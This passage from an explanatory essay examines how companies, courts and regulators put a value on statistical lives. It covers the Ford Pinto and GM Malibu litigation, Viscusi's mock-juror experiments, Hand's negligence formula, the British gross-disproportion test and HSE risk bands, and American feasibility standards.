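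Sources disagree about where Ford got its $200,000. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says it came from the compensation that courts typically awarded for a death. But according to the textbook *Engineering Ethics* (2006), NHTSA had put the cost of a death at $200,725 in 1972. Ford seems to have used this figure, since the match is too close to be an accident. NHTSA's figure rested on the old lost-earnings method, and most of it was lost productivity, as a teaching case from the Australian business school AGSM shows.

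At $10 million per death, the 180 deaths alone come to $1.8 billion, so the $11 design is easily worth its cost. That comparison is a little unfair to Ford because prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973. In 1973 money, $10 million is about $1.4 million, which puts the deaths at about $250 million. The design is still worth its cost, although adjusting for the lower incomes of the time would shrink the margin. After subtracting the value of the injuries and burned vehicles from the design's cost, it was worth having at any value of life above about $690,000.

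### What the courts decided about the Pinto

The best-known lawsuit, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, arose from an accident in May 1972. According to the California Court of Appeal's 1981 opinion, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body.

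Ford had built the car in October 1971, so the 1973 memo can't have influenced its design. Viscusi writes that lawyers nevertheless used the memo in court to make Ford look callous. The appeal court relied on other evidence in its account of what Ford's managers knew. In Ford's own tests, hitting a barrier at 21 miles per hour punctured a Pinto's tank. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak at that speed, and neither did cars with the tank above the rear axle at 31 miles per hour. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space around the tank would together have cost $15.30 a car. With those changes, the tank would have been safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about the speed of the crash that killed Gray.

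Harley Copp, the former Ford executive in charge of crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead because omitting or delaying the changes saved money. In April 1971, managers discussed a report by Ford's engineers on how much the company could save by delaying changes to its fuel systems.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge said he would order a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages, and the appeal court upheld that decision. According to LexPlug's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company Case Brief*, the court held that a company acts with malice if it sells a product it knows has a dangerous defect and consciously disregards public safety to increase its profits.

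Another jury acquitted Ford. Indiana had prosecuted the company after three young women burned to death in a Pinto in 1978, and the judge told the jurors that Ford was guilty if it had been indifferent to the danger.

The appeal court's account of the facts mentions no estimate by Ford of how many people the Pinto's design would kill. Managers knew what the remedies cost, but there is no sign that they compared this with a value for the lives at stake. The result could have depended on the value they used. At $10 million per death, the $15.30 package is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a fatal fire over a car's life by at least 1 in 650,000. At the $200,000 that NHTSA was then using, the reduction has to be at least 1 in 13,000, so a manager who conscientiously followed the official figure could have left the Pinto as it was.

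### The General Motors memo

Also in 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated for General Motors how much it was worth spending to prevent deaths from fuel fires. He used $200,000 per death too, and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 for each new car. Viscusi's figures show how the sum works, with 55 deaths among the 5 million cars produced in a year:

55 × $200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $2.20

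Ivey wrote that it was impossible to put a value on human life and that no design could prevent fire in every accident as long as cars carried flammable fuel.

The memo resurfaced in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. A speeding drunk driver had hit the car from behind, and Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. Their lawyers said General Motors could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank further from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

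Viscusi thinks the company's main mistake was using far too low a value of life. By the time of the trial, economists' estimates were around $7 million, which would make preventing the fires worth $77 a car. Even in 1973 prices, that is about $20, more than enough to pay for moving the tank. He also criticises how the jury chose its $4.8 billion award, which it based partly on how much General Motors spent on advertising.

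One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The jurors' complaint wasn't that $200,000 was too low, and a larger number probably wouldn't have satisfied the juror who said this. A lawyer for the burned passengers said the jury wanted to tell General Motors that human life is more important than profits.

Viscusi lists eleven punitive awards of at least $100 million in American injury cases involving vehicles or tyres. In five of them, including the Pinto and Malibu cases, part of the case against the company was that it had analysed the risk. This is weak evidence that the analyses caused the awards, because lawyers search for documents showing that a company knew about a danger, and a case in which they find one may be stronger for other reasons. He therefore tried to isolate the effect of the analysis in an experiment.

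### Judge Hand's formula

The size of these awards is surprising, because American law seems to invite companies to do exactly this kind of sum. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, decided in 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, states it using B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of an accident without it, and L for the loss if the accident happens. Someone who leaves out the precaution is negligent if:

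B < P × L

Suppose a guard rail would prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 accident. The expected loss is $100, so leaving out the rail is negligent if it costs $50 but not if it costs $150.

Ford's memo applies the same reasoning to a whole year's vehicles. The burden is $11 per vehicle, and the expected loss is about $4 per vehicle ($49.5 million spread over 12.5 million vehicles). On those figures, Ford wasn't negligent. If each death is valued at $10 million, the deaths alone make the expected loss $144 per vehicle, and Ford was very negligent.

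The formula also appears to favour the plant's owner. His burden is the $12 million he would give up by not changing his process, which is more than the $10 million expected loss to his neighbours. He could therefore argue that a respected judge has already accepted that a large enough gain justifies a risk.

That would read too much into the formula, which doesn't specify how to measure the loss. Hand's case was about a barge that broke loose and sank, and money can replace a barge. Someone who measures a neighbour's loss by the payment she would accept to bear the risk could easily get a figure above $12 million.

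Someone found not negligent may also still owe damages. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Gray's family sued Ford on this basis alone. A company that pays every victim under strict liability will still leave out a precaution that costs more than the damages it expects to pay, but the victims or their families get some compensation. Under the negligence formula, a company that passes the test keeps the savings and the victims bear the loss, which is very close to the potential compensation test.

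Still, anyone who accepts Hand's formula should find it odd to punish a company for using it. If leaving out a precaution isn't even negligent under the formula, it can hardly be malicious. Viscusi tested whether jurors would agree.

### How mock jurors treated a careful company

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave descriptions of a car accident to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. In the versions compared here, a company could have changed its cars' electrical system for $400 per car, or $40 million in total, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $4 million each. The company decided against the change. Courts had already awarded a victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. After reading standard legal instructions, each person said whether the company should pay punitive damages and how much.

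The versions differed mainly in whether the company had compared costs with benefits and what value of life it had used. In one version, the company used the $800,000 from the court award, much as Viscusi believes Ford and General Motors did. In another, it used $3 million, the figure NHTSA then used in its own analyses. Both values are below $4 million, so in both versions the analysis supported leaving the design unchanged.

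Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, added versions that might make the company look better and gave them to 206 new participants. In one, a staff engineer did the analysis and the company never used it. In the other, the company said that similar analyses had led it to strengthen its doors and improve the cars' stability. It said the extra cost to consumers was too great in this case, and that it had made other changes that might save more lives for less money.

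| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85 percent | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company ignored (2002) | 89 percent | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its usefulness (2002) | 76 percent | $1 million |

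When the company had used the regulator's method and figure, the typical award was ten times as high as when it had done no analysis, and almost three times as high as when it had used the lower value of life. Viscusi suggests that the jurors treated the company's value of life as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. A juror who wants to teach a company that life is worth more than it thinks will name a bigger sum if the company used $3 million than if it used a lower value.

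Analysis had a much smaller effect on whether participants chose to punish the company at all. An abstract of the working paper says analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but the published article says only that sound analysis did not make them less frequent. About 85 percent of participants wanted to punish a company that had done no analysis, so the share had little room to rise. Most participants evidently objected to something other than the analysis, perhaps simply that the company had known of a possible risk in the car and had not removed it.

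### Whether the jurors made a mistake

Viscusi thinks they did, and partly blames hindsight. After an accident, jurors compare a dead person with a cheap part that could have saved him, and forget the millions of cars in which the part would have made no difference. In one of his examples, a six-year-old boy, Sergio Jimenez, died after being thrown from a Chrysler minivan, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. A better door latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for new tools. Judge Frank Easterbrook described the same problem in a case about a passenger who was injured when someone pushed an escalator's stop button. He wrote that the passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", while the people saved by an easily reached button are invisible.

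In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a comment on the experiment, MacCoun accepts the results but doubts that hindsight bias explains them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Researchers detect it by comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't. Everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why awards differed between versions. Viscusi also didn't show that people thought an accident more likely when the company had analysed the risk. MacCoun suggests that the results may instead reflect a conflict between cost-benefit analysis and ordinary ideas about blame.

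On this second view, jurors condemn the company because it knowingly gave up other people's lives to save money. They might think a company was careless if it failed to notice a danger, but ruthless if it predicted ten deaths and went ahead. This view would explain why the jurors in one of the General Motors trials kept telling an interviewer that the company "knew". The law often draws a similar line between carelessness and conscious disregard.

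Feigenson adds that Viscusi and his co-authors, who collected these studies in a 2002 book, judge juries by whether their awards deter inefficient behaviour, ignoring retribution. (ExxonMobil sponsored part of the work, though Feigenson doesn't hold that against the research.) Punishment is a legitimate aim for jurors awarding punitive damages. The California court in Grimshaw's case said that the main purposes of such damages were punishment and deterrence, in a passage quoted in Advocate's *Punitive damages*.

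Jurors in the experiments were most lenient toward the company that said it was saving its customers money and had found cheaper ways to save lives. This fits the second view quite well, because the company no longer seemed to be exchanging lives for profit. But its explanation changed several things at once, and 76 percent of people still wanted to punish it.

The $10 million award is harder to reconcile with the second view. A company that values a life at $3 million shows more concern for its customers than one that uses $800,000, so jurors punishing callousness should have penalized it less. Anchoring explains this result better. Viscusi's *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* describes another experiment, in which 353 people received a formula for setting punitive damages. Few used it correctly, and many abandoned it for a number suggested by a lawyer or by news of similar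 cases.

Jurors could be right that a company deserves punishment and still be very bad at choosing the amount. Feigenson reports that the book found people shared moral intuitions about how badly a company had behaved but turned them into erratic sums of money.

The mock jurors may also have been right by Viscusi's own standard. The "sound" analysis rejected a change costing $4 million per life because NHTSA valued a life at $3 million. But Viscusi says that economists' estimates at about that time were around $7 million. At that value, the change would have prevented $70 million worth of deaths for $40 million, and Hand's formula would have required it. The company may have made an honest mistake by trusting the regulator, and an honest mistake doesn't justify punitive damages. But good economics supported the jurors who thought the company should have fixed its cars, even if economics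 wasn't their reason.

The awards would have changed the company's decision, too. If all ten deaths had led to verdicts with the $800,000 in compensation and the median punitive award, a company that had done no analysis would have paid $18 million, much less than the $40 million cost of making the cars safer. A company that had valued life at $800,000 would have paid $43 million, slightly more than the cost. One that had used the official figure, and so had done the best analysis, would have paid the most, at $108 million.

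Replacing juries with judges may not remove this perverse incentive, which is the most worrying part of the results. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than mock jurors did. But MacCoun points out that other studies have found hindsight bias in judges, and that groups are somewhat less prone to it than individuals. Viscusi had compared judges with jurors who were deciding alone. But according to Feigenson, the book's experiments found that deliberation made punitive awards larger and less predictable.

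### Why Viscusi wants firms to use the official figure

Viscusi argues that a company should make a product as safe as its customers would want if they understood the risk. When he was writing, the Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million. At that value, an average buyer would pay up to $91 for a safety feature that removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Since competition passes the cost on to buyers, the company is spending the buyers' money on their own safety, much as the authority was in the programme case.

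He blames the court cases for a change in how companies behave. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. It had estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and had done nothing. The company attributed 13 deaths to the defect. At $9.1 million per death, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, which exceeds the estimated cost of the recall even without counting injuries. By early 2015, the administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which come to $455 million at the same value per death.

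Investigators found no sign that General Motors had ever made such a comparison. A company memo told employees to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "deathtrap" in their reports. Viscusi thinks the company had learned from cases like the Malibu that frank analysis was dangerous. He admits that nobody has shown this, and a company might discourage talk of defects because recalls are expensive. Still, the ignition switch case shows that a company can let people die without putting a dollar value on their lives, and using the official figure would have been an improvement.

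The argument is much weaker for hidden defects than for optional safety features. Someone who declines to pay $100 for extra airbags has made a choice, but a driver whose car has a faulty switch thought she was buying a car that worked. Viscusi recognises that she has lost something she was entitled to expect. In the survey of household chemicals he conducted with Magat and Huber, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that reduced the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When the risk rose by 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy the product at any discount, and the rest wanted an average of $2.86 off.

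People who care unusually strongly about safety can avoid a dangerous job but not a danger they don't know about. Some estimates put the value of a statistical life for such people at $20 million or more. Viscusi concludes that the official figure may be a minimum for deaths caused by defects, although he would keep using it unless people's stronger reaction to added risk proves rational.

The argument doesn't apply to the plant's owner, because his neighbours aren't buying anything from him. Viscusi himself separates product risks from environmental hazards, which have no market price and which he says government regulation can deal with.

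### Protecting the analysis and pricing the penalty

To encourage companies to analyse risks openly, Viscusi proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The company would have to follow the procedures federal agencies use and adopt the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If its analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth the cost, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the victims' lawyers could not introduce it separately. The company would get no protection if it left out a feature that its analysis showed was worth having.

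He also considers a stronger version, in which companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval. A company that then adopted every feature that passed the test would have a defence against claims that its design was negligent. Government review would give officials a chance to catch a company that had understated the danger, and would make the decision partly public, unlike the plant owner's private calculation.

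The difficulty with a safe harbour is that Ford could have qualified for it. Its memo used roughly the value of life that NHTSA had published, and found that the safer design cost more than it was worth. Under a safe harbour based on the official 1973 figure, a company could have left out an $11 part that would have been worth $144 at today's value of life, or about $20 after adjusting for inflation, and burn victims' lawyers could not have used the analysis against it. The official figure is much better now, but a rule that protects companies that use it will also protect them from the consequences of its errors, and make those errors harder to discover, since people sometimes learn that a figure is wrong when a company's analysis is read to a jury.

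Besides the value a company placed on a life, the safe harbour could hide evidence that the company knew of a danger and didn't warn its customers. That evidence matters even when removing the danger would cost too much. A fair version of the rule would protect the company's design decision only if it had told buyers about the remaining risk.

Viscusi would use the same figure to set penalties for companies that behave badly. If the authorities are sure to catch a company, it should pay the value of a statistical life for each death, in compensation and punishment combined. If they have only a 1 in 10 chance of catching it, it should pay ten times as much, so that companies don't profit from concealment. At that tenfold rate, the penalty for the 13 deaths from the ignition switch would be $1.18 billion. The law at the time let NHTSA fine General Motors no more than $35 million, or about $2.7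 million for each of those deaths.

A penalty of that size would have given General Motors a strong reason to recall its cars in 2007. But it puts a price on causing a death, and a company that can pay may decide to go ahead. The plant's owner, certain of being caught, would pay $10 million out of his $12 million and keep the rest. Someone who sees the payment purely as a deterrent would not object, because the gain exceeded the loss. The jurors who wanted to tell General Motors that life is more important than profits would have thought he was still putting profits first.

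## Safety rules that demand more of those who create a risk

British law would let the plant's owner weigh his gain against the value of the lives at risk, but a gain of $12 million would not be enough. A factory owner in Britain has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the deaths and injuries it would prevent. Officials can turn down a crash barrier that costs slightly more than the official value of the lives it would save, but someone whose business creates a danger has to keep spending well past that point, even though both use the same official value.

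### The coal mine case

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An underground road in a colliery had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been "reasonably practicable" to secure the road's roof and sides. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still quotes two of the judges to its inspectors. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" demanded less than everything physically possible. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and escaped liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

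So a precaution is required unless the owner proves that it costs too much. The duty also applies to public bodies. The Coal Board was a nationalised industry, and the court held it to the standard because it ran the mine.

In most cases, nobody needs to do a calculation. HSE inspectors usually check whether a company follows established good practice, and the company can't use cost-benefit analysis to get out of it. Where no good practice exists, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how the sum works. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and it will run for 25 years. At £1,336,800 per death, the official value in 2003, the expected deaths over those years come to:

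20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

Injuries bring the total to £9,283. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should spend no more than that to rule out the explosion. HSE multiplies the figure by 10 because the accident would be so severe, so the company might have to spend about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller multiplier.

### The plant under the British test

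HSE has never published a formula for the multiplier. Its rules of thumb go back to evidence it gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. As HSE summarises them, a precaution can cost up to three times its benefit when it protects workers. For members of the public, the multiplier is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. HSE also doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer. The table applies these multipliers to the plant's one expected death, valued at $10 million.

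| How the danger is classed | Multiplier | Gain the owner would have to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | 1 | $10 million |
| Low risk to the public | 2 | $20 million |
| Low risk to the public, from cancer | 2 | $40 million |
| Risk to workers | Up to 3 | Up to $30 million |
| High risk to the public | 10 | $100 million |

The owner's gain is only 1.2 times the neighbours' loss, so he fails at every multiplier HSE suggests. This assumes he may count the $12 million as a cost of leaving his process alone, which seems fair because HSE lets companies count lasting losses of output that a precaution causes. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, so that every company faces the same standard.

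The owner's existing process also makes the new one harder to justify. A company may relax its precautions when circumstances change, but only if the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable. If a safer option is reasonably practicable, HSE won't accept one that protects people less, even if it is much cheaper. HSE makes an exception for a business that couldn't exist without the more dangerous design, and inspectors then ask only how to make that design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, and the owner would struggle to claim the exception because his plant already runs without the new process.

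If he stood to gain more, say $25 million, he would clear the lowest multiplier. But HSE warns that risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company has not made a convincing case if it clears the multiplier by less than a factor of three. If the fumes were three times as dangerous as his engineers thought, the neighbours would lose $30 million, which is more than he would gain.

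With a reliable estimate and $25 million at stake, he could go ahead without paying or asking the neighbours. The multiplier therefore works much like counting each death someone causes twice. It makes imposing a risk harder to justify, but a project with large enough gains can still go ahead.

But the extra weight doesn't apply every time someone becomes less safe. In one of HSE's examples, a fan clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them out towards the public. The company subtracts the public's added risk from the workers' benefit, giving the two equal weight. A passer-by could complain, as the residents in the traffic example might have, that she faces more risk so that someone else can be safer.

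### Limits on the risk to one person

British regulators also limit the risk to each individual, because under the multiplier alone anyone could impose any risk for a large enough gain. This approach began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, so that the public and Parliament could comment on them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. Its guideline figures are as follows.

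| Yearly risk of death to one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if the company has reduced it until more would cost grossly too much |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The limit for the public is more than four times the average person's risk of dying on British roads in 2025 (about 1 in 44,000), so it rules out only severe dangers. But HSE doesn't let a company average the risk over a whole town. It suggests imagining the person most exposed, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest the hazard.

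If each year the plant earns its owner $12 million and its fumes add a 1 in 100,000 risk for each neighbour, the risk falls in the middle band and he has to pass the test of gross disproportion. If 1 in 100,000 is instead each neighbour's total risk over 25 years, the annual risk is 1 in 2.5 million, which is in the lowest band, although the plant is still expected to kill one person. HSE doesn't usually press for further precautions in that band, but the owner still has a legal duty to take any that are reasonably practicable. He also can't reach the lowest band by making twenty changes that each add a 1 in 2 million risk to the same neighbours, because HSE tells companies to assess the whole system and not each hazard in isolation.

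The individual limits don't depend on how many people are at risk, a weakness Huemer found in such limits generally. A plant that exposed 100 people to a 1 in 1,000 risk each year would break the limit, although it would be expected to kill only one person every ten years. The owner's plant is expected to kill someone every year but stays within the limit. HSE gives extra weight to large numbers of deaths only when they happen together, reasoning that people dread one accident that kills ten more than ten accidents that kill one each. It therefore gives no extra weight to the deaths of people killed one at a time by fumes.

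Limits on risk also need a reliable estimate of the risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider how much danger the developers of the most advanced AI systems should be allowed to create. A limit might, for example, bar a system from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think such limits are more principled than limits on what a system can do, but harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They think regulators have a better claim than companies to set the limits. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) similarly define tiers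 of risk by a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself.

### The campaign against "gross"

In 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court rejected the test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because Parliament had asked employers only to do what was reasonably practicable. Nail reports in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that his law firm, Burges Salmon, urged the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to replace the test. The taskforce agreed, and proposed asking whether a precaution is proportionate, given the level of risk. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also recommends that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable.

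If "proportionate" means that a precaution may not cost more than its benefit, this proposal would bring back the ordinary cost-benefit test. The owner of a nuclear plant could then impose a $10 million risk for a $12 million gain. UK ministers have been more cautious. They promise in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry, with any changes final by the end of 2026, and to keep the present level of protection. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is also rewriting its principles and expects the final version in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). HSE is reviewing its 2001 general guidelines but doesn't intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

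The government's main example is a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. At the usual estimate of about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the target corresponds to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, the edge of the lowest band. Ministers complain that the target leads regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit. But they also say they will keep the standard model of radiation, in which every dose carries some risk. Under that model the upgrades do have a small benefit, so the better complaint is that they cost far too much for it.

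That complaint applies more strongly to a power station than to the plant. If a reactor costs more to build, customers pay more for electricity, and almost everyone is a customer, including the reactor's neighbours. A rule that makes them spend five times the official figure on their own safety has the same fault as an overpriced public programme. The plant's neighbours, by contrast, don't pay for the owner's precautions. It would make sense for the multiplier to depend on who pays, but HSE's rules of thumb depend only on the size of the risk and whether it falls on workers or the public.

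### American rules that set the comparison aside

Several American laws go further and don't base the standard on the value of a statistical life. Waisman describes two alternatives to cost-benefit analysis. Under a feasibility standard, an agency reduces a risk as far as it can without threatening an industry's survival or competitive stability. Congress used this approach in the Occupational Safety and Health Act and in parts of the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. Under a health-based standard, such as the national air quality standards, the agency sets a safe level and industry has to meet it whatever the cost, even, in theory, if companies go bankrupt. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit comparison.

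Under a feasibility standard, an agency could forbid the plant's owner from adopting the new process, however much he stood to gain, because the plant can survive without it. Under a health-based standard, his gain would also be irrelevant, and the decision would depend only on whether the agency considered a 1 in 100,000 risk safe.

The 2015 wastewater rule for power stations shows how far a feasibility standard can depart from cost-benefit analysis. The agency estimated the rule's yearly costs and benefits at two discount rates, which determine how much less a future dollar counts than a present one.

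| | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $479.5 million | $471.2 million |
| Yearly benefits, full range | $450.6 million to $565.6 million | $387.3 million to $478.4 million |
| Yearly benefits, middle estimate | $463.0 million | $397.0 million |
| Shortfall at the middle estimate | $16.5 million | $74.2 million |
| Cost divided by middle estimate | 1.04 | 1.19 |

The rule fails the cost-benefit test at both rates on the middle estimates. The agency adopted it under Clean Water Act standards such as "Best Available Technology Economically Achievable". According to Waisman, some of these standards involve weighing costs, but none requires a formal comparison of total costs and benefits.

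Officials still considered cost. Of the five options they fully analysed for existing power stations, they chose the second most expensive. The most expensive would have cost another $56.5 million a year, at the 3 percent rate, and by their estimate would have prevented no more deaths from heart disease. They had already dropped a sixth option for existing stations, mainly because of its cost, but required it for new ones. British inspectors also accept more risk from an old plant than from a new one, because adding equipment later usually costs more than designing it in.

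The rule would have passed the British test easily. Its cost exceeded the middle estimate of its benefits by 4 percent at one discount rate and 19 percent at the other, and even HSE's lowest multiplier allows a cost of up to twice the benefits.

### Whether people should pay more than safety is worth

*Pricelessness and Life* (Keating 2005) defends both American alternatives. It responds to Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who thinks accident law contains a tragic conflict because people believe life is beyond price yet constantly trade it away for convenience. His example is the road tunnel under Mont Blanc, which shortened the drive from Rome to Paris and whose builders expected about one death per kilometre.

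Keating agrees that people have to trade lives for other goods, but denies that they have to do so at a market rate. An efficient rule like Hand's formula requires the precautions that one rational person would take if she bore all the burdens and received all the benefits. This has the merit of counting everyone equally. But it also treats physical safety and fine wine as interchangeable at some price, so it allows some people to die for the convenience of others if enough others benefit. Keating thinks this is unfair to the people who die. In his view, safety is a precondition of a decent life, and nobody may put another person in serious danger except for something of comparable value.

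He uses this idea to explain why a feasibility standard requires precautions that raise prices but not ones that would close an industry. If a precaution adds a dollar to everyone's bill, nobody loses anything comparable to a life. But if it closes an industry, people lose their livelihoods and perhaps a product they depend on, and those losses might be comparable to a life.

The argument covers only what Keating calls significant risks, and the plant's may not be one. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before it could regulate benzene. According to the lead opinion, a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 risk of death significant, but a 1 in a billion risk clearly was not. A 1 in 100,000 risk is one-hundredth of the first and 10,000 times the second. Someone who judges significance by each neighbour's risk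 could decide that Keating's argument doesn't apply, even though somebody will probably die.

In "Against Feasibility Analysis" (2010), the legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued that agencies should abandon feasibility standards. They found that feasibility analysis leads to too much regulation in some cases and too little in others, because what an industry can afford has little to do with how much harm it does. Waisman, who favours such standards, quotes their conclusion that there is "no reason for agencies to use feasibility analysis".

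Suppose a very profitable industry could prevent one death a year for $150 million, and a struggling one could prevent four for $20 million but would have to close if it paid. A feasibility standard would require the first precaution but not the second. A cost-benefit test at $10 million per death would do the reverse, preventing three more deaths for $130 million less. Spending that $130 million on other safety measures at $10 million per death could prevent another 13.

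Part of this objection depends on the profitable industry's $150 million being spent on road junctions instead. Its shareholders would probably not spend it that way, so the 13 extra lives are hypothetical. But four people do die each year because the struggling industry can't afford to protect them, and Keating's principle gives a poor reason for letting them die if the industry makes something that nobody much needs. He acknowledges that a feasibility standard takes market success as evidence that an industry is worth having, and he calls this a powerful challenge to his ideal of fairness.

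Defenders of feasibility could reply, as Waisman does about the fishers, that a cost spread over enough customers is trivial for each one. Masur and Posner could answer that customers pay for many such rules. If 150 million customers each paid a dollar a year for each of 200 rules like the profitable industry's, they would spend $30 billion to prevent 200 deaths. The same money could prevent 3,000 deaths at the official rate.

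The British rule avoids the worst results in both cases. Because HSE ignores a company's ability to pay, the struggling industry would have to spend its $20 million, which is half of what the four lives are worth. The profitable industry could probably refuse its precaution, which costs 15 times its benefit and so exceeds HSE's highest multiplier. Nobody has shown that the right ceiling is two, or ten, and in that respect the British rule is as arbitrary as the American ones. But it differs from cost-benefit analysis only when a precaution costs between one and about ten times its benefit, as leaving the plant's process unchanged does.
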